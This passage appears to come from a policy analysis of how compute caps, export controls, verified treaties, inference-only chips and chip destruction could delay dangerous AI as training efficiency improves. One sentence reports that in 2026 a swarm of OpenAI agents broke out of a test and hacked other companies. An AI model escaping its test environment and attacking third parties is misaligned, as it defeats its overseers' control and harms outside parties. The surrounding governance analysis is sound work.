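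Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer data and counted some of the later training. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The formula makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

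The next step separates better methods from bigger training runs:

C = k × ln(F) + b

If the quality of methods and data, b, rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k), where k is how much capability extra compute brings. The main result was a factor of about six a year, with a range of 2 to 50 depending on which family of models was used to estimate k. If extra compute brought only half as much capability as assumed, the same rise in b would mean a 36-fold reduction instead of a sixfold one.

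MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) studies models from 2023 to 2025 more directly. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. In the median result, the compute required fell 16-fold per year, halving every 2.9 months. An average weighted by the author's judgement of the data gave a fall of about 60-fold per year, halving every two months. The results for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, which casts doubt on the method, since each line is fitted through only two to eight models. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

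In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the results depended on models such as Grok 3, which had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another large model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but pointed out that developers may tune newer models to do well on the tests, and that newer models often use more compute for each answer, which the method doesn't count. For the following year, the critic's forecast implied a gain of about 13-fold and the author's implied 20-fold, so they disagreed less than it first seemed.

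MIRI's estimate applies to matching existing capabilities. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods and train on the outputs of stronger models. A project trying to surpass every existing model would have less help, so the computing power it needs might fall more slowly.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a guess of about tenfold a year for the gain, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four estimates and arrives at a much lower figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. But the main one of the four concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it, so the result is a better guide to how many AI researchers a secret project could run on its chips than to what it could train.

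### The lifetime of a limit

Assume that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. Nobody knows the real requirement, and this number is simply the highest limit in the treaty proposals described earlier. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year of 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. With faster 8-bit arithmetic, it would take about half a year. The site falls short by a factor of eight, and efficiency gains close the gap after:

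t = ln(R / S) / ln(g)

R is the compute the capability requires today, S is what the site can supply in a year, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. The table gives the number of years until each site could train the system in a one-year run:

| Yearly gain | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
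| 10-fold | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 16-fold | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The finished system would arrive up to a year after these dates, because the training run takes time. The calculation also assumes that the people at the site learn about each improvement as soon as anyone makes it. If they had to rediscover everything themselves, the limit would last longer.

If the assumed requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer shifts by one column in the table. If the capability took 10²⁸ FLOP, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need the time the table gives for a site with 1,000. If it took 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would already be large enough. A well-hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which inspectors can't rule out today, could already perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. An extra factor of ten between the limit and the compute needed for the capability adds about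 two years if efficiency improves threefold a year, but less than seven months if it improves 60-fold.

Better chips shorten these times for anyone who can still buy them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A project with a fixed budget would then close the eightfold gap in 1.4 years instead of 1.9. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, a secret project would have to rely on the chips it already had.

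### Whether efficiency would keep improving under a limit

Past gains in algorithmic efficiency may be a poor guide to progress under a limit on training compute, because some improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000-fold.

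At the scale of 2023's largest models, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from balancing model size and the amount of data better. Much of what looked like a series of new discoveries may therefore have come from using these two at ever larger scales. In runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade could be as low as 20-fold, or about 35% a year.

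If this is right, a cap on training would slow progress because developers could no longer gain efficiency by making their runs larger, and researchers would find it harder to learn which ideas work at scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer brings a 10- to 50-fold gain in large runs, but such improvements can bring little benefit, or even do harm, in small ones.

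The evidence for this is thin. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their conclusions about 10²³ FLOP depend on extending a trend to runs 100,000 times larger. Better data can also save compute without larger runs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year even though training compute grew little.

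New ideas in AI don't always take many chips to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with hardware equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of chips that small.

A cap would therefore probably slow efficiency gains, but not stop them. The slowdown would be greatest for capabilities beyond those of existing models. Developers could still train new models on the outputs of existing ones, so the compute needed to copy the existing models' abilities could keep falling.

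### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues expect two effects when training becomes more efficient. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. In 2017, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount can train a more capable model. The biggest spenders are therefore usually the first to reach a new capability, and others reach it later.

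If a leading developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a secret project uses 1.3 × 10²⁶, and methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years the developer's run will be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and the project's to just over 10²⁷. The project will still be about eight times behind, but it will have passed the developer's starting level.

As with the hidden project in Plan A, the leader's progress offers some protection if the danger is military dominance, but none if the danger appears at a fixed level of capability. In the second case, a compute limit delays the harm until the compute needed to reach that level falls to an amount that somebody reckless can get.

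The leader can also use its stronger models for defence, which could reduce some of the dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability, but the attacker may have the advantage. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model had designed.

The leader's advantage can also shrink if extra capability stops being useful. Systems for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up. A treaty that freezes the leaders' models imposes a similar limit. Developers who comply can't use efficiency gains to build more capable models (the performance effect), while a secret project can still benefit from any gain it learns about.

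In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone has equal access to new methods and keeps spending the same amount. In practice, leading developers keep some methods secret and have increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The basic model also leaves out the theft or publication of an AI model's weights, either of which can spread a capability immediately.

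### Training across many small sites

A developer could also get around a limit on cluster size by training one model at many small sites. Each site trains on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly exchange their updates to the model over the internet. Slow connections make this less efficient than training in a single data center.

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, owners would have to register clusters above the 16-H100 threshold. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if they work together or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Training across unregistered sites would therefore be illegal, but hard to prove, because if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

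MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second limit to make this harder. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, which is the amount on 16 H100s. This would affect chips with more memory relative to their speed than an H100, because fewer of them could share an unregistered site. MIRI estimates that the second limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The training would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one might report it.

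These numbers could be too high or too low, because they come from a simulator that extends the results of published experiments to scales nobody has attempted. They also assume today's methods. Performing 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 5,000 sites with 16 H100s each, running for a year at 40% utilisation, and slow connections would raise that number. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same result would take about 550 sites after two years and 20 after five. Keeping 5,000 secret sites running would be a huge operation, but one organisation could probably manage 20.

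### Lowering the limit

Regulators could lower the limit as efficiency improves so that it keeps covering the same capability. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ within 6.3 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and within 2.5 years if it improved 16-fold a year. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100s for a year, and at $30,000 each those chips cost $2.4 million. Many companies and universities could afford that, so inspectors would have far more organizations to watch.

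Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a measure stops being effective its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point first and the tracking of new chips to last longer. Tracking could also weaken eventually, because cruder chips would become good enough to break the limit on computing power, and somebody might be able to make them in a secret factory. That factory would still be easier to find than the small data centers that could break the same limit. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether ordinary graphics cards could also be used for violations.

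Some proposals prepare for lower limits by monitoring runs that they don't ban. The two treaties with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require a licence for runs above 10²⁵. MIRI's proposal, which has a limit of 10²⁴, would monitor runs above 10²², which a single H100 could complete in about ten months. A threshold that low covers a lot of ordinary research, and it doesn't remove capable models that already exist.

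### Restricting the research itself

Governments could instead try to slow the efficiency gains by banning some AI research. Scher lists 28 ways to support and verify such a ban, without deciding which research it should cover:

| Target | Number | Examples | Possible cost to science or privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, searches, sting operations | Investigators search the homes and computers of innocent researchers |
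| Known AI organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, approval before publication | Employees work under surveillance, and harmless results appear late |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks on training code, training data and users' requests | Software reads people's conversations with AI systems |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Secrecy for algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Outside scientists can't check or build on the work |

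Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, mainly make violations less likely or less damaging, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Many ways of checking compliance with a limit on computing power have precedents in other fields. A US programme that rewards people who report financial crime has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and government inspectors have worked full time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Other precedents are less encouraging. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so. Polygraphs have not proved reliable for screening employees.

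Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to find secret projects. At known organisations, automated checks could look for forbidden work and involve a person only when they found something suspicious. Inspectors could also check whether large training runs used methods that were unknown before the ban. A secret group could still discover such a method on a few chips, but could not use it on a monitored cluster without risking detection.

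A ban could slow progress a great deal if people obeyed it. Scher informally guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because few people would risk prison and investors would leave. Tadepalli's central estimates are that research effort has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, and that each doubling of all the research ever done has made AI about 2.1 times more efficient. Based on these estimates, closing the eightfold gap would take roughly seven years if effort stopped growing but didn't fall, and roughly 70 years if it fell to a tenth of its previous level. If efficiency had been improving 16-fold a year before the ban, closing the gap at a tenth of the previous effort would take about ten years.

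This calculation probably overstates how effective a ban would be. It assumes that a tenth of the research brings a tenth of the progress, but the people who carried on might be among the best researchers. A government running its own secret project would also protect its researchers from prosecution. The project's progress would depend on the research effort it could gather and the foreign work it could steal, not on how many academics elsewhere had stopped.

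Restrictions on research would harm science immediately. Nobody can reliably predict which research will make AI more capable, so officials would have to either ban some harmless work or allow some dangerous work. Safety researchers also train models and invent new methods, so a broad ban could slow the safety work that a pause is meant to allow time for. Scher warns that governments could misuse their enforcement powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. That risk is small for whistleblower protection and much greater for searches and monitoring software on researchers' computers.

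Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems, which is still a fairly small number of people to watch. But AI systems are taking over more of that work, and they are easy to copy and much harder to find than people. Once these systems can do all of it, a secret project will need only chips, and the threat of prison will do little to slow its research.

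## Which measures reduce the risk, delay it or eliminate it

Current measures restrict where chips may go and require some developers to report on their models. Proposed treaties would cap training, replace chips with less capable ones, or switch them off. To judge any of these measures, we need to know which route to harm it addresses, who stays outside it, how they respond, and how long it lasts.

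### Reporting thresholds

The 2023 US executive order made developers tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which remains in force, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Since August 2025, companies that release such a model have had to notify the European Commission, test the model, work to reduce its dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine violators in August 2026.

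These rules address accidents and misuse at companies regulators already know about. The EU's duties apply to models companies put on the European market, and the Act exempts systems built only for military use, so it would not cover a government's secret project. The duties would also not cover a capable model trained with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with a tenth of the compute in just over two years.

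A developer can also get better results from a model after training, by letting it reason for longer or answer the same question many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this as one of four techniques for getting around training thresholds. It reports that researchers increasingly see the thresholds as useful for deciding which models to examine first, but not enough on their own to govern AI.

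Reporting therefore reduces the risk a little, and only if officials can act on what they learn. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add an emergency power to shut systems down. According to the blogger Zvi's first look at the bill in *AI #179 Part 2*, its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI spending, and it wouldn't require them to bring catastrophic risk below any set level. One Commerce Department official would enforce it, and because the bill would permanently override state laws, nobody else could step in if that official did nothing.

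### Customer checks and export licences

On 16 November 2026 the US government restricted remote access to American chips. The Korea Times reports that overseas data centers that serve companies from countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

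The rule seems to have had some effect. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping its older Hopper chips to China, although the US government allowed those sales and they had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the price of renting GPUs in Asia fell after the American crackdown on smuggling. Prices would fall if Chinese customers had to leave the market, but they could also fall because supply grew.

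Chinese developers can still use chips made in China and American chips that smugglers have already brought in. Nanos, Patel and Sherman claim in *No Red Flags* (2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about one kilowatt each, that is at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2025 and close to the top of its range. Chips that arrived during 2026 may explain some of the difference.

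Congress is considering a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat renting out controlled chips as an export. The House passed it by 269 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not scheduled a vote by the time of *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, a November podcast with Schneider, Patel and Nanos. The bill would cover only clusters rented to a single customer and large enough for frontier training. A Chinese company could still rent smaller clusters or pay to use a finished American model.

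Patel, a chip industry analyst, opposes the bill and would rather tighten controls on the machines that make chips. One argument for continuing to rent chips to Chinese companies is that the owner can cut off access, whereas nobody in America can turn off a chip that Huawei has made and installed in China. But cutting off access prevents a company from getting a model only if it happens before training ends. If an American cloud company had cut off Moonshot AI the day after it finished training Kimi K3, Moonshot would still have had the model.

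The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to report their location. Mondaq reported that by early October 2026 a House committee had passed it and a companion version was in the Senate's annual defence bill. In November senators were still considering proposals to track chips. Experts disagree about how soon such checks could work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, gave location tracking through secure chip hardware their lowest readiness rating, for technology without a working prototype. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on a chip's location, user and use, which they think the government could introduce in about a year.

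The checks work mainly by making smugglers easier to punish, since knowing that a chip is in the wrong country does not stop it from computing. Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a smuggler would make a $5 million profit on $10 million of chips, but would lose that profit and pay a $20 million fine if caught. By the deterrence formula used earlier, a 20% chance of getting caught is enough to make the crime unprofitable. The chance would have to be higher for a smuggler who lives where American courts can't collect the fine.

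Export controls mainly delay China's developers. They reduce the total risk only if the leading companies use the extra time for safety, and they do nothing about a dangerous project in an American data center. Governments can also lift them quickly. The Trump administration declined to enforce its predecessor's main rule on chip exports, approved the sale of some advanced chips to China in December 2025, and tightened access again less than a year later.

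### A verified cap between states

MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Developers have already completed many training runs above the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but not train new ones on that scale.

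Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Two other plans would allow larger runs. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and stricter legal liability for AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for two decades. It relies on licences tied to compute thresholds, bans on dangerous abilities such as self-improvement, and a requirement to justify a system's safety.

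Aguirre's cap is close to the size of the largest recent runs. A researcher told Nautilus that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the run would have used about 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the assumptions used earlier. The cap would prevent much larger runs, but developers could legally keep training at nearly Astra's scale while improving their methods.

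Under MIRI's cap, developers couldn't legally match today's 10²⁷ FLOP models for about six years if efficiency improved threefold a year. A higher cap is much easier to enforce because a violation would require tens of thousands of chips rather than about 80. But it leaves less time to respond to a breach, as *AI breakout time* argues in proposing a pause modelled on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Developers who could legally train large models would keep their staff, methods and equipment ready to train larger ones.

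Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. Their argument depends on several conditions:

- No existing model is already dangerous. If one were, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained.
- Inspectors find the existing chips, because new chips can't make the unmonitored ones any less dangerous.
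- Governments restrict research. Otherwise ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system.
- AI still needs large amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, cut requirements about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress at once. Another such invention could undermine the treaty with little warning.
- Governments are willing to stop violators, first with sanctions and if necessary by disrupting their projects.

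Some of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost. *The Closing Window* (2026) rates how hard it would be to reverse developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI. It rates the release of autonomous AI models and the arrival of methods that depend less on large training runs as "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of new chip production as "difficult".

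The halt might also need to last for decades. In Gan's example, a voluntary agreement between two rivals fails in less than two years because computing power keeps growing. Scher and colleagues expect that strong pressure from a US–China coalition would make countries comply, but that it would work less well on the two countries leading the coalition. They concede that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

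While the treaty held, it would stop developers from building dangerous AI through large training runs at monitored sites. It would also reduce the risk from secret projects, but how much would depend mostly on how many chips inspectors failed to find. It would do little to reduce the misuse of existing models.

Getting the treaty signed may be harder than verifying it. Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI risk, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris predicts that a deadly AI accident will instead push Trump and Xi into a direct deal. He says the technology to verify such a deal with confidence does not exist today.

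### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan to pause AI development by having factories switch from making chips that can train models to making chips that can only run them. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarised the plan in Mint and concluded that such a pause could last "a decade or more".

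Training and inference both start by passing data through the model to get an answer. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to change each weight. Inference-only chips restrict operations needed for this backward step, so even a huge number of them couldn't train a new frontier model efficiently. A stricter version has the weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Companies already make such chips, but few customers want one while better models keep appearing, so a pause in developing new models would make them a better investment.

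The stricter version, in which inference-only chips have fixed weights, would also close a loophole. With general inference-only chips, a developer could cheat by running the model on them during reinforcement learning and using a small number of hidden training chips to update the weights. A chip with fixed weights couldn't run the updated model.

Inference-only chips can still run AI agents that hack computers, and they can let an existing model reason for longer. Holliday says the chips would stop a model from training its successor. They wouldn't stop thousands of copies of a model from doing theoretical work on better training methods, although the copies couldn't test their ideas on a large scale. The chips would also still run an approved model that turned out to be dangerous.

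Until inference-only chips were available in large numbers, owners of older, training-capable chips would have to register them, and inspectors would check that nobody was using them for training. Governments could also require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends this as a temporary measure for American developers. Once production of inference-only chips had increased, the older chips would be phased out, except for some in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared and transparent research.

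This phase-out addresses the weakness in Gan's agreement game, where growing computing power gave rivals less and less time to respond. In a hardwired pause, new computing power would be useless for training, and nobody could replace hidden training chips as they wore out. The time to respond would then shrink mainly because of better algorithms.

The promise of a decade therefore depends on how quickly algorithms improve, as the Mint article acknowledges. Assume that a run that clearly advances the frontier takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, about ten times what 100,000 H100s can do in five months. A secret project with a year to complete it would need this many H100s:

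| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 400,000 | 89,000 | 20,000 |
| 2-fold | 400,000 | 12,500 | 390 |
| 3-fold | 400,000 | 1,600 | 7 |
| 6-fold | 400,000 | 50 | Less than one |

The top row uses the lowest estimate of past gains in small training runs. At that rate, a violation after ten years would still need a site large enough for satellites to find, unless someone disguised it. A pause would slow progress towards that rate if most gains depend on large runs. At the usual estimate of threefold a year, seven chips would be enough after ten years, so a ten-year pause would need an almost perfect count of the old chips unless research slowed sharply.

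Fithian is optimistic about that count. He told Nautilus that expensive hardware leaves "paper trails a mile long", since American companies that hide a purchase from the tax authorities lose a large deduction. A government that wants a secret project doesn't need a tax deduction, so this reasoning only works for businesses. Fithian also said that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. That is doubtful for the end of 2025, when China had nearly 2 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled ones, and no American lab used more than about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

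The plan also requires that the US and China both want a pause if each can verify that the other is complying, and that both have the patience to keep it going. Inspectors have to monitor chip factories strictly, and engineers have to finish verification tools that are still in development. Barnett and colleagues gave inference-only hardware a middle rating, meaning that making it work would take significant effort. Researchers would also have to show that a determined government couldn't restore a chip's ability to train AI models.

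If those conditions held, the hardwired pause would block large new training runs more reliably than a legal cap, because an owner can break a cap by changing the software on a chip but would need new chips to break a hardwired pause. The pause would only delay dangerous development on the hidden training chips that remained.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler option, a ban on making any new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify it because a modern chip factory is too large to hide, and one country might impose it alone as a last resort. They think the ban could delay dangerous AI by decades without controls on existing chips or research, but only if the world doesn't already have enough compute to create it. Unlike a hardwired pause, the ban would also deprive people of new inference chips.

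### Switching chips off and destroying them

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown of known chips reliable, even when every other check on those chips leaves some doubt. But an owner who expels the inspectors can switch the chips back on.

Destroying the chips removes that option only if the factories also close. Epoch AI's estimates imply that factories produced around 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, they could replace a cluster of 100,000 in about three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, anyone who wanted to build superintelligence might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries much longer to intervene than if the chips had stayed in monitored data centers.

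Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips so that people can continue to use existing AI. They think good verification and a firm will to enforce the rules would be enough to stop a breakout. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments could find all the relevant facilities with little effect on ordinary computers. That may be true for the largest data centers, but not for small ones.

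Inspectors couldn't destroy chips they had failed to find. If they destroyed 99% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, the remaining 202,000 H100-equivalents would each be as powerful as before. But violations would be easier to recognise if all AI chips were illegal, because finding one running would be proof, whereas an inspector who finds legal chips has to work out what they are computing.

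Even if destroying chips and factories succeeded completely, people would still know how to make chips and train models. Copies of existing models would survive on ordinary storage drives, and somebody with a few dozen overlooked chips could run one. The destruction would therefore prevent large training runs for perhaps a decade, and for longer only if somebody kept watching for new factories.

A government could also destroy another country's chips. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, relies on the threat of sabotage to deter states from building destabilising AI. An attack requires no treaty or consent from the rival, but it does require good intelligence about where the chips are, and it could start the kind of war that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

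### What the restrictions cost

The strong measures would deprive people of AI systems better than today's and of any medical or scientific discoveries those systems would have made. The size of this loss depends on how useful existing models remain. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that when AI company leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, shares fell in a day by 3% at Nvidia, 6% at Intel and 11% at SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI. But an analyst told the newspaper that there would be no "material slowdown" in the AI companies' growth, because they could keep selling access to current models. He was probably thinking of a short pause. Over ten years, the gap between the models people had and those they could have had would be much larger.

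Safety research could also suffer. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that making AI safer and making it more capable are almost inseparable, so banning capabilities work would hold back safety work. Under the treaties described above, researchers could still study existing models, which may be enough to learn how current systems deceive or disobey, but they couldn't test whether a safety method works on a more capable system. A few monitored projects or scientific preserves would allow some of these tests.

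Capabilities might jump when limits end. Suppose that during a five-year pause the world's computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple every year. When the pause ended, a developer with the same share of the world's chips could train with 3⁵ × 3⁵ ≈ 59,000 times as much effective compute as before. If the supply of training chips had stayed the same, the increase would be 243-fold, all from better algorithms. If the chips had been phased out, developers would first have to build new ones, which would spread the increase over years. Governments could also spread it out by raising a cap in steps. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only after safety researchers had a years-long record of success, and would then allow a single, globally monitored project.

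Concentrated power is harder to avoid, because somebody has to decide which models to approve and who may use large clusters. The paper proposing the hardwired pause warns that developers of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Fist and colleagues reject any measure that requires a new regulator likely to be misused, for instance to favor a few companies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their treaty, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive without a treaty.

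Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as believing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so the US probably needs an international deal. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make AI safe. If that takes one or two more years of work, America could slow down alone and stay ahead.

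### Resilience as an alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject drastic restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to make factories noticeably more productive because owners had to redesign them. They expect AI's effects to take decades too. They think most of the danger comes from how people use AI rather than from its development, so society has time to adapt. For example, after automated trading was thought to have contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new safeguards that halt trading.

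Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that measures to contain a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because inequality and other familiar problems would then be the main danger. Resilience also covers a gap in compute monitoring. No inspector could find a stolen model running on a few dozen chips, but fixing software vulnerabilities and producing vaccines faster would help protect against it.

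Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks cost much less than defending against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have an advantage for a while. A superintelligence might also use technology that nobody has prepared for. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people are firmly in control. But the companies recovered, as one would expect in a resilient society.

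The choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm a needless restriction would do. If a needless halt would do one fiftieth of the damage that a necessary halt would prevent, halting is worthwhile when the chance that it is needed is above about 2%. If it would do a quarter of the damage, the chance must be above 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a probability on their view.

Fist and colleagues recommend investing in both resilience and verification technology. But for people who fear extinction, resilience can't replace a halt, because recovery from extinction is impossible.

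### The measures compared

None of the measures eliminates the risk as defined earlier. Each leaves at least one way to develop dangerous AI, usually with hidden chips or existing models, and each depends on continued enforcement.

| Measure | Route it acts on | What stays outside | Likely response | How long it lasts | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Accidents and misuse at known developers | Secret and military projects, efficient models | Developers use less training and more inference | A few years, unless regulators lower the threshold | Reduces the risk slightly |
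| Customer checks, export licences and location checks | Training by rivals on American chips | Chinese chips, chips already smuggled, American projects | Smuggling, and more chipmaking in China | Until China makes enough chips or US policy changes | Delays rivals |
| Cap of 10²⁷ FLOP | Training runs larger than today's | Smaller runs with better methods | Developers improve their algorithms | Probably a few years | Closes the route to larger runs at monitored sites, and delays more capable systems |
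| MIRI's treaty | Most training of general models, and research on new methods | Hidden chips, existing models | Secret projects, possibly by states | Decades if research nearly stops, otherwise a few years | Closes the route through large runs at monitored sites, and reduces the risk from secret ones |
| Hardwired pause | Large new training runs | Hidden training chips, existing models | Cheats hoard old chips or try to alter new ones | A decade if algorithms improve slowly or the chip count is nearly perfect | Closes the route through new chips, and delays projects that use hidden ones |
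| Switching chips off | All use of known chips | Hidden chips | The owner expels inspectors and restarts | Only while the power is off | Closes the route through known chips |
| Destroying chips and factories | Large training runs, and most use of AI | Overlooked chips, copied models, knowledge | States try to rebuild in secret | Perhaps a decade, or longer with inspections | Closes the route through large runs, and reduces the risk from existing models |
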